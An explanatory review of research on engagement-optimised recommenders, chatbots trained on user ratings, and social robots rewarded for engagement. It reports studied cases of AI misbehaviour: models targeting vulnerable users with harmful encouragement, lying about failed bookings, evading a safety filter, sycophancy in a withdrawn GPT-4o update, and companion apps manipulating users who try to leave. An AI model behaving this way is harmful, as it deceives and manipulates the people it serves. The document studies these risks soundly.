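Removing an algorithm is a poor test of the effect of introducing it. Everyone in the 2020 experiments had already used the platforms, often for years. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed its internal documents, made this objection in an interview reported by Stars and Stripes (2023). She argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would fill a chronological feed too, and that Meta had temporarily introduced some of its strongest measures against extreme posts. According to Stanford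 Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, one of the lead researchers, accepted that the findings apply only to the algorithms as they were that autumn and that increasing people's exposure to some content might have more effect than reducing it. The results from X, where adding the ranking had an effect and removing it did not, make both points more plausible.

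People with chronological feeds were also still indirectly exposed to ranking. They saw posts from friends with ranked feeds, and the ranking partly influenced what those friends chose to share, as Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Having people leave the platform altogether avoids some of this exposure. In the same project, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users joined a trial in which some deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. Those who left Facebook reported slightly less support for Trump, but the difference did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

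The null results still count against the stronger versions of Russell's claim. If recommendations were radicalising most users quickly, a three-month study of more than 23,000 people would probably have found some sign of it, and so would the experiments with YouTube's videos. Recommendations could still be changing users slowly or affecting a few people severely, but evidence for either would have to come from other sources.

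### Why a positive effect doesn't show that the algorithm gained

The ranked feed on X raised engagement and moved opinions to the right, but it may not have held users' attention by changing their opinions. It showed more entertainment, and its posts had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. People may have used X more because the posts were more engaging, and changed their minds because more of the posts were conservative. If so, X would have gained just as much engagement even if nobody's opinions had moved.

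Giving everyone the same feed at the end of the experiment could separate the effect of changes in the users from that of the posts themselves. Suppose the ranked feed adds ten minutes a day. If people who had it for months still spend two minutes a day longer than the others once everyone has the same feed, then about two of the ten minutes come from changes in the users and the rest from the posts. Gauthier and colleagues did not run such a comparison.

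The reranking experiment gives some reason to doubt that making people more hostile increases engagement. Increasing users' exposure to hostile posts made them feel colder towards the other party, but didn't significantly change how long they stayed, how often they returned, or how often they liked or reposted what they saw. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. With 1,256 participants, Piccardi and colleagues could have missed a small difference, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users might profit from one. The experiment also lasted only a week, which is too short to show whether colder feelings lead to more clicks later.

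Russell's explanation requires that changed users are worth more to a platform and also that the system learned to change them because of that gain. A commenter on zdgroff's post suggested asking whether training would still favour the same system if extreme content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because such content attracts clicks immediately. Evans and Kasirzadeh propose a similar test for whether a system exploits user tampering. Their test suits simulations, where researchers can decide whether recommendations affect users. On a real platform, engineers would have to simulate users who never change, or have the system choose between an item that gets more clicks immediately and one that gets fewer but makes people easier to please later.

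### What outsiders can't test

Studies done without a platform's cooperation are limited by the methods available to them. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers and could reorder only the posts that X had already sent, so to increase exposure to hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. The imitation YouTube used real recommendations but did not personalise them from anyone's viewing history, so it could not test the part of the system that learns about a particular viewer. Gauthier and colleagues relied mostly on participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and X could have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without telling the researchers.

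Working with a platform solves some of these problems but can compromise researchers' independence. Malhotra said that the 2020 research would have been impossible without Meta, which paid for it and handled the individual data. Meta had no right to block the results, and Michael Wagner, the independent academic who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous. But Iyer reports that Wagner also concluded that the company had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". If a company decides which questions are feasible, it can prevent researchers from studying those it finds awkward.

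The EU's Digital Services Act offers another route by allowing approved researchers to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks to society in the EU. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. In principle, researchers could use the law to obtain records of what people saw or the results of a company's own tests, but none of the experiments described above relied on it. The law also helps outsiders observe platforms more than it helps them run experiments, because access to data doesn't let them assign users to different feeds, retrain a recommender or survey the people in a company's past tests.

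Companies already have most of what they need to test whether their recommenders change users' preferences. Netflix regularly keeps a small share of its subscribers on an older recommender to measure its progress. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms run such "holdout" experiments for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit to independent audits. A year would give slower changes time to appear. To detect a preference shift, the companies would also have to survey both groups about something other than the product, and put them on the same feed for a while before the experiment ended.

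## Chatbots trained on user approval and engagement

A chatbot can write a new message for one reader at one moment, whereas a recommender can only show people what somebody has already made. If a woman tells a chatbot that she is thinking of leaving her husband, it can answer her doubts in her own words and change its approach as soon as she objects. People also tell chatbots things that a recommender would have to infer from clicks, such as that they are lonely or have just stopped drinking. Because almost every reply is new, a company can't have staff rate the content in advance, as YouTube does with some of its videos.

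Engineers first train a chatbot's language model to predict text, then to imitate good replies. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Traditionally the scores have come from paid annotators or from a reward model, a second model that predicts what annotators would prefer. Companies are increasingly interested in ratings from users, which cost nothing and reflect what customers like.

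Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, identify a risk in training chatbots on feedback from users instead of annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's thumbs-up comes with a conversation that reveals something about the user, so the model can learn to exploit different people in different ways.

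### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up to especially good replies and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad rating for each reply, whereas older methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message. The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings.

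| Setting | Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Support for the plan | Encourage it, and sometimes explain how |
| Booking | The user wants a flight, for example, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
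| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model had behaved well apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, changed in the same way.

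None of this required planning ahead, because a chatbot can gain approval immediately by telling someone what they want to hear. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten, the process became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm.

### Singling out the few

In the first version of the therapy setting, every simulated user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward sound advice instead. Background information implied that these users were independent and that the rest were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice.

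Suppose 1,000 people each give a thumbs-up when they like a chatbot's reply, and 980 of them like sound advice while the other 20 like harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that gives everyone encouragement gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the reply it likes gets all 1,000. The harmful replies raise the score by only about 2%, but the score includes no penalty for the harm. An engineer who read 50 of this model's conversations at random would find, on average, one harmful reply.

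The cue that separates the groups can be subtle. The model still learned which users to target when their background did not describe them as gullible. Any detail that tends to go with a person's ratings can serve as the cue, and useful personalisation relies on the same kind of detail.

### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data.

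The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A judge is less likely to object to that question because a helpful assistant might also ask it. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations that remained.

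Standard tests would have given little warning. Williams and colleagues tested the models for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and the one that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy setting, so a company relying on these tests would have become more confident in a model that was hardly any safer.

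The researchers also let one model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and it sometimes described deceiving people for their own benefit. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

### Whether real users reward harmful replies

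Like the simulated political feed described earlier, this experiment is limited by the design of its simulated users. They rewarded harmful replies because the researchers designed them to, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, and they did not test their models on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority gives this kind of feedback. That is reasonable, but their model also received background information about each user's character, which a real chatbot might have to infer from a long conversation or from stored memory of earlier ones.

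*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from real users. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used automated tools to study 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to believe falsehoods, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which concerned false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

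In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire messages for people to send to partners or relatives. Some users later told Claude they regretted sending these messages, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given at the time can't reflect regret that comes later.

This result supports the assumption that some people approve of replies that may harm them, but it comes from comparing different conversations. People who want reassurance may give higher ratings in general, and Sharma and colleagues note that some may sincerely want to defer to an AI system. Users' ratings also aren't the only source of the problem. The researchers tested a reward model that engineers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it too sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

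### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable replies.

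A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the frank reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5.

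OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it based on that result. The trial had the same flaw as the new reward signal, because it too relied heavily on whether users liked the replies.

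OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had little to gain from blaming its own training. But it changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without users' ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. There is also no sign that the updated model singled out vulnerable people. Its flattery was widespread, which helps explain why OpenAI noticed within days. A model that behaved badly with only 2% of users could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

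OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even if trials with users went well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people eventually tire of flattery. However, rewarding a chatbot for users' satisfaction months later could also give it an incentive to change what satisfies them, as with recommenders that plan ahead.

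Complaints continued after the withdrawal. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, which it praised, or by asking a rival chatbot the same question. Others, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted affirming replies and found them helpful. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts related to sycophancy, so their data can't show how common either attitude is. If both groups rate replies, a model could get good ratings from both by flattering only the people who welcome it.

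### Hearts, replies and return visits as training data

Meta has tested users' reactions as a reward with real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that people can attach to a message from the company's assistant. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers chose this reaction partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

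They then compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts each. Giving hearts a small weight in training raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies had become more cheerful, but the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

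The version with the larger weight also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the version without hearts, and sometimes did so at every turn. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so hearts and goodbyes tended to occur together in the training data. This is an example of causal Goodhart, since saying goodbye sooner doesn't make a conversation more pleasant. Both versions that learned from hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour may please users briefly at the expense of longer-term engagement.

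Another Meta project explicitly aimed to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engineers trained the model mainly to write replies that annotators found more engaging, then compared new versions with old ones in week-long tests on users. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users chatted with them.

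The engineers also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. They used these predictions to help choose example replies for training, but decided against using them directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the reward would have encouraged sycophancy. They also tend not to rate clarifying questions, so the reward would have favoured long answers over useful questions.

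Annotators' preferences also proved to be an unreliable training target. In one version, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, yet people used the characters 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now try to keep the share of new replies that score higher below 65%.

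Each step of this training dealt with a single reply, but Meta judged each version by users' engagement over a week. As with recommenders, such tests can favour a version that changes its users even if the model never plans to change them. The tests measured how much people used the product, so they can't show whether people valued the extra conversations or became more dependent on them.

### When users say goodbye

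Meta's experiment with hearts produced a chatbot that ended conversations too soon, but several companion apps try to prolong them. These apps offer ongoing friendship or romance with an AI character, and most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

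Five of the apps responded with what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation an average of 37.4% of the time. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

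| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Participants also rated how they felt when they received the reply. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry participants wrote back briefly to object. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

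A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gave clearer evidence that greater enjoyment was not why people stayed. The promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but enjoyment stayed at about 57. The effect was about as large after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

The experiments somewhat exaggerate the difference between neutral and manipulative farewells. The neutral farewell gave people nothing to answer, while the manipulative ones invited a response, so an innocent question might also have kept people talking. Many replied out of politeness, and in a sample of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters said again that they were leaving. People also stayed only a short time longer, and they were being paid to take part. The results show that manipulative farewells influence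 what people do in the next few minutes, but not that they create a lasting habit.

The audit also doesn't show why the apps respond this way. A company may have instructed its characters to keep people talking, or trained them on engagement. The model may also be imitating clingy characters in fiction. Flourish's record shows that a companion doesn't have to behave like this, but commercial testing could favour the most effective tactic. When 1,137 other people read an exchange containing one of these replies, the plea and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to stop using the app, but the promise of one more thing did not. A company that tracked both engagement and complaints would have reason to keep using that promise.

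### Love, sentience and long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer relationships with chatbots. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that they had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label each message for features such as whether it expressed romantic interest or whether the chatbot implied that it was sentient. In a sample of 560 messages, the labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

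The researchers then calculated how many messages remained in the conversation after each kind of message, allowing for how far the conversation had already gone. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after messages without it. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

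A chatbot that declares its love may keep people talking, but someone who is already infatuated is likely both to talk about love and to stay longer, whatever the chatbot replies. The calculation can't separate these explanations because it adjusts for a message's position but not for how absorbed the user already was. The 19 people were also volunteers who reported harm, and the study has no comparison group of people who had similar conversations without harm. Attachment to a machine may be even stronger when it has a robot's body.

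Even if declarations of love do prolong conversations, training may not have taught the chatbot to make them for that reason. Language models learn from fiction and real conversations, in which people often return affection, and the models tend to match the user's style. Some participants had asked for romantic role-play. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often deny optimising for time spent on their products, and the chat logs don't show how OpenAI trained its models.

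To show that training was responsible, a company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with a reward based on engagement or approval, and randomly assign users to them. Han and colleagues did this with a reward based on hearts from users, and compared the number of hearts, the tone of the replies, and the number of goodbyes and follow-up questions. In a longer study, researchers could also measure declarations of love, claims of sentience and the length of conversations, and ask users months later whether they were glad they had spent the time.

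## How robots learn from engagement and compliance

A robot can learn from people's engagement as a video feed does, but it doesn't have to wait for a click or a rating. Software estimates how engaged a person is from what the robot's camera or microphone records, and that estimate becomes the reward for what the robot has just said or done. Lindsey, a guide robot at The Collection, a museum in Lincoln, England, learned this way from ordinary visitors for eight weeks.

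### From video to an engagement score

Engagement is a state of mind, and researchers have no agreed definition of it. In *Are you still with me*, Del Duchetto, Baxter and Hanheide (2020) relied instead on people's ability to recognise it. Three people familiar with the robot Lindsey watched nearly six hours of video from its head camera and moved a joystick to show how engaged the visitors looked from moment to moment. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict these ratings from the video. The network gives one score between 0 and 1 for everyone in view combined. The videos showed 2.4 people on average, so a fascinated child and two bored parents might together get a middling score.

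The raters agreed only moderately from second to second, with an average correlation of 0.56, which rose to 0.72 when the researchers smoothed the ratings over 26 seconds. The score also measures engagement only indirectly, because the raters judged it from appearances and the network predicts their judgements. *Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) includes examples in which a man looking at the robot's screen scores high and a girl looking elsewhere scores low. A visitor absorbed in an exhibit might therefore look less engaged than one staring at the robot.

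Newer systems combine video with sound and transcripts. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a yearly competition. On conversations between adults, the best team's estimates had an average agreement of 0.74 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, and the organisers think progress is levelling off. On children playing with a robot, the best scores were 0.58 for engagement with the task and 0.46 for social engagement. The children's scores may overstate how well the systems would work in practice, because the organisers tested only moments when all the human raters agreed, and a working robot also has to act in ambiguous ones.

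### How Lindsey chose its next action

Lindsey offered four themed tours of five or six exhibits each. At first it followed a fixed order and let visitors choose whether to hear more about each exhibit. Visitors started more than 2,300 tours in its first 103 days but finished only about 18% of them. When Lindsey returned to service in December 2021 after the pandemic closures, Del Duchetto and Hanheide let a learning algorithm choose the order of the exhibits and decide when to give the longer description.

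The algorithm's inputs were which tour the robot was giving, which exhibits the group had seen, what the robot had just done and how engaged the group had looked. It kept no profile of individual visitors, so in Andriella and colleagues' terms this was adaptation, not personalisation.

The engagement model produced a score about once a second. The software averaged the scores over each action, such as describing an exhibit, and classed the average as low, medium or high. The reward was a random number from the matching third of the range 0 to 1, so it averaged 1/6 for low engagement, 1/2 for medium and 5/6 for high.

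Every reward was positive, and Del Duchetto and Hanheide note that this favoured longer tours. The robot would earn more from a group that looked bored through six actions (about 1.0) than from a group that looked fascinated during one action and then left (about 0.83). Each action counted once however long it took, so the robot gained by fitting in more actions rather than by making each one longer.

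Lindsey chose its actions using value iteration, which estimates the same Q-values as Q-learning but works from explicit counts of what has followed each action in each situation. Before every tour, the algorithm calculated these values backwards from the last possible step and added a bonus for unfamiliar actions. During the tour, the robot took the permitted action with the highest total, and afterwards the algorithm added the tour's record to its counts. Lindsey planned only to the end of the tour and did not discount later rewards within it.

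The bonus was

√(1/N + L/(20N))

where N is how often the robot had taken that action in that situation and L is the number of steps left. With ten steps left, an action that the robot had tried once got a bonus of about 1.22, which is more than any single reward. After 100 tries, the bonus was only about 0.12. Records of thousands of fixed tours gave the algorithm good estimates for the old routine from the start, so the bonus steered it towards alternatives.

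### What changed in the museum

During the eight weeks of learning, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than under the fixed policy and were 30% more likely to finish a tour. Del Duchetto and Hanheide then brought back the fixed policy for two weeks, and the results returned to their earlier levels. This makes other explanations less likely, such as visitors having more time to spare after the lockdowns. But the check lasted only two weeks, and the researchers did not assign visitors to the two policies at random.

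The robot learned to vary its route according to how engaged the group looked. It gave the longer description most often at the first few exhibits, and later in the tour only when engagement was medium or high. The algorithm now decided whether visitors heard more, where previously the robot had asked them, although they could still stop the tour or walk away. Removing the question may itself have lengthened the tours, since being asked gives people a natural moment to leave. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the new routes.

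Measured engagement fell during the learning phase, even though the reward was based on it. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made visitors harder to read. Masks would explain why the scores rose again in the last two weeks only if fewer visitors were wearing them by then. Another possible explanation is that the algorithm maximised the total reward for the tour, not the average. If the average reward per action fell from 0.50 to 0.45 while the number of actions rose by 22.8%, the total would still rise by about 10%. Keeping half-interested visitors who would otherwise have left would lower the average but raise the total.

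The study did not test for manipulation. Del Duchetto and Hanheide measured how far visitors got and how engaged they looked, but not whether they enjoyed the longer tours or learned more from them. Visitors may simply have preferred the new tours. The results also don't show what behaviour this reward would produce after more training, because the algorithm had tried only about 13% of the possible combinations of situation and action.

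### Rewards in other social robots

Engagement is one of many signals researchers have used to train robots. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) surveys physical robots that learn by interacting with people. The table gives some of its examples.

| Robot's task | What earned reward |
|---|---|
| Telling stories | A rise in the listener's engagement, estimated from body movements |
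| Telling jokes | Laughter and smiles |
| Telling jokes (another robot) | The listener's spoken verdict, from "very funny" to "not funny" |
| Interrupting someone who is reading | Signs that the reader was aware of the robot |
| Helping with a memory game | Hints that led the player to a matching pair, minus a cost for each hint |
| Helping people with dementia make tea | The person staying focused and completing the step |
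| Serving drinks | Customers served, minus penalties for keeping people waiting or turning away while they spoke |

Some of these rewards are much closer than others to what the person wants. Someone making tea presumably wants the tea, so a completed step is a reasonable sign that the robot helped. Someone who is reading may not want to be interrupted, but the robot in that study learned which combination of waving, approaching, making sounds and calling the person's name worked best on each reader.

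Asking people for explicit feedback avoids some of the guesswork but has its own biases. Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train robots tend to give more praise than criticism, and to give less feedback as training goes on.

### One robot under three rewards

*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards directly. For 12 days, a 28-centimetre humanoid robot gave directions and chatted beside the floor maps in a Japanese shopping mall. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family wrote what the robot said. For each encounter, a learning algorithm chose one of six speaking styles, each combining a slow, normal or fast voice with concise or detailed answers.

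The algorithm learned separately under three definitions of success, with about 480 encounters for each. The first was a rating of at least 6 out of 7 from the visitor. The second was a conversation that ended with thanks or a farewell, and the third was a conversation of at least two exchanges. Three of the researchers watched by video and voted on whether an encounter met the second or third definition.

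The method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each style. Before each encounter, it draws one rate at random from each range and uses the style with the highest draw. A style with few trials has a wide range, so the method still tries it sometimes. As evidence builds up, the ranges narrow and the method chooses the better styles more often.

The three rewards led to different ways of speaking. For ratings, the algorithm favoured a normal pace, with either concise or detailed answers. For farewells, it favoured a normal pace and concise answers. For longer conversations, it mostly used slow, concise speech or fast, detailed speech. The fast, detailed style had the highest success rate under that reward, at 59.8%, but failed in all eight of its trials under the farewell reward. Eight trials is a small sample, but if the true success rate had been 35%, close to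 that of most other styles, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been only about 3%.

Song and colleagues suggest that fast, detailed answers made visitors curious and gave them more to ask about. Visitors may also have asked again because they had not understood the answer, and the reward would have counted that as a success too. The algorithm treated each encounter separately, so it had no incentive to influence what happened later. For longer relationships, they propose reinforcement learning with rewards such as repeat engagement. That would give robots the same incentive to plan ahead that recommenders have.

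### Robots that run on language models

Language models also let robots interpret people without a purpose-built engagement model. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that approaches people to collect their trash. Its software sends video from the robot's camera to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 and tells it to focus on the person's subtle body language and rely on evidence visible in the video. One version requests five independent analyses of each clip. Gemini's description of the person could serve as a reward as easily as Lindsey's score did, but here it only helps the robot interpret the person.

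According to *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, language models let robots tailor their emotional tone and style to the listener and start interactions themselves, based on what they infer about the situation. The review also reports that users like being able to make broad adjustments, but that very detailed controls can make a robot seem less like an intelligent social partner. Designers who want a robot to seem intelligent therefore have a reason to leave more decisions to its software.

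Most of these robots' personalisation is fairly shallow. Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026), in *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, explain that engineers usually put facts about the user and past conversations into the language model's prompt, or use reinforcement learning to adjust to immediate reactions. They propose adding the components of a recommender, including a lasting profile of each user's tastes and a ranking of everything the robot could do next. To sustain engagement, the ranking could cover how long to wait before speaking or when to interrupt.

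A robot built this way would learn from people's reactions as a feed does, but with less information about what else they might have liked. A feed shows several items at once, while a robot usually performs only its top-ranked action and detects the reaction to that one. Huang and colleagues list filter bubbles among the known harms of recommenders and propose safeguards for privacy and fairness. Their paper presents a design with worked use cases, but no evidence yet of how people would respond.

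### Balancing engagement against learning

Researchers who build tutoring robots want children to learn, and they can test learning separately from engagement. *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 67 children aged four to six who were learning English or growing up bilingual. Over three months, a robot called Tega met children at school for six to eight weekly sessions. It told each child a story from a picture book, asked questions and invited the child to retell the story. For one group, the robot used Q-learning to choose books to suit each child. A second group had the same robot with a fixed curriculum, and a third had no robot.

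Half of the reward was for engagement, which the software estimated from how animated the child's face was and whether the child answered questions. The other half was for learning, based on the words and grammar the child reused when retelling the story. Park and colleagues combined the two because a reward for learning alone might have led the robot to always pick the hardest book.

A reward for engagement alone could have led the robot to choose books that excite a child but teach her little. Suppose one book makes a child as animated as she ever gets, but she repeats only simple phrases she already knew. Under the study's scoring rules, she gets 100 for engagement and 0 for learning, an average of 50. Another book leaves her fairly calm, but she answers the question and reuses a new word in a sentence that is hard for her. That scores 50 for engagement and 100 for learning, an average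 of 75. The second book therefore gets the higher combined reward, although the first would get the higher reward if only engagement counted.

Children in the personalised group learned and remembered more of the target words, and used more of the target sentence structures, than children in the other two groups. The personalised and fixed-curriculum robots differed only in their choice of stories, so this is good evidence that personalisation helped. But no group had a robot rewarded only for engagement, so the study can't show how much the learning half of the reward contributed.

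In an earlier Tega study, the robot's reward depended only on children's facial expressions. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes how 34 preschool children played a Spanish vocabulary game with the robot over two months. The algorithm chose the robot's emotional reactions, such as laughing, yawning or cheering the child on. The reward gave 40% of its weight to how positive the child's face looked and 60% to how engaged it looked. Children's expressions became more positive with the personalised robot and less positive with one that did not adapt. The children also learned Spanish words, but Gordon and colleagues report a benefit from personalisation in the children's expressions, not in how much they learned.

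### When compliance is the reward

The obvious measure for a robot that coaches patients is whether they do what it asks. *Towards an Adaptive Robot for Sports and Rehabilitation Coaching* (Ross, Broz and Baillie, 2019) proposed a robot that would learn how to keep people exercising. Stroke survivors tend to do fewer of their exercises once they are at home, often because they lack motivation, and doing more could greatly improve their recovery.

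However, a refusal can be a considered decision. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot that reminded people to eat, go for a walk, take their medication or use the bathroom. If someone said no, the robot kept trying. One or two attempts were enough for everything except using the bathroom, perhaps because that reminder made people uncomfortable. If we judged the robot by how many reminders worked, we would count such discomfort as a failure to persuade.

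Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, designed a more careful reward for a robot that leads shoulder exercises. The robot decides how many repetitions to request in each set. Sensors on the patient's arm count the repetitions, and after each group of three sets the robot asks how the exercise felt. GPT-4 converts the answer into an effort score out of 10, and 94% of its scores were within one point of a physiotherapist's.

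Four-fifths of the reward depends on how many repetitions patients complete compared with how many they could manage that day. If the robot were rewarded for patients' obedience instead, it could ask for very little. A patient who can do ten repetitions but does only the three requested has complied perfectly, but the score for this part of the reward is only (3/10)², or 0.09. The remaining fifth favours moderate effort. Bettosi and colleagues point out that without it, the robot would push patients at the risk of injuring them. In their simulation, a patient who is asked for too many repetitions still does as many as possible, so only the effort score discourages excessive demands.

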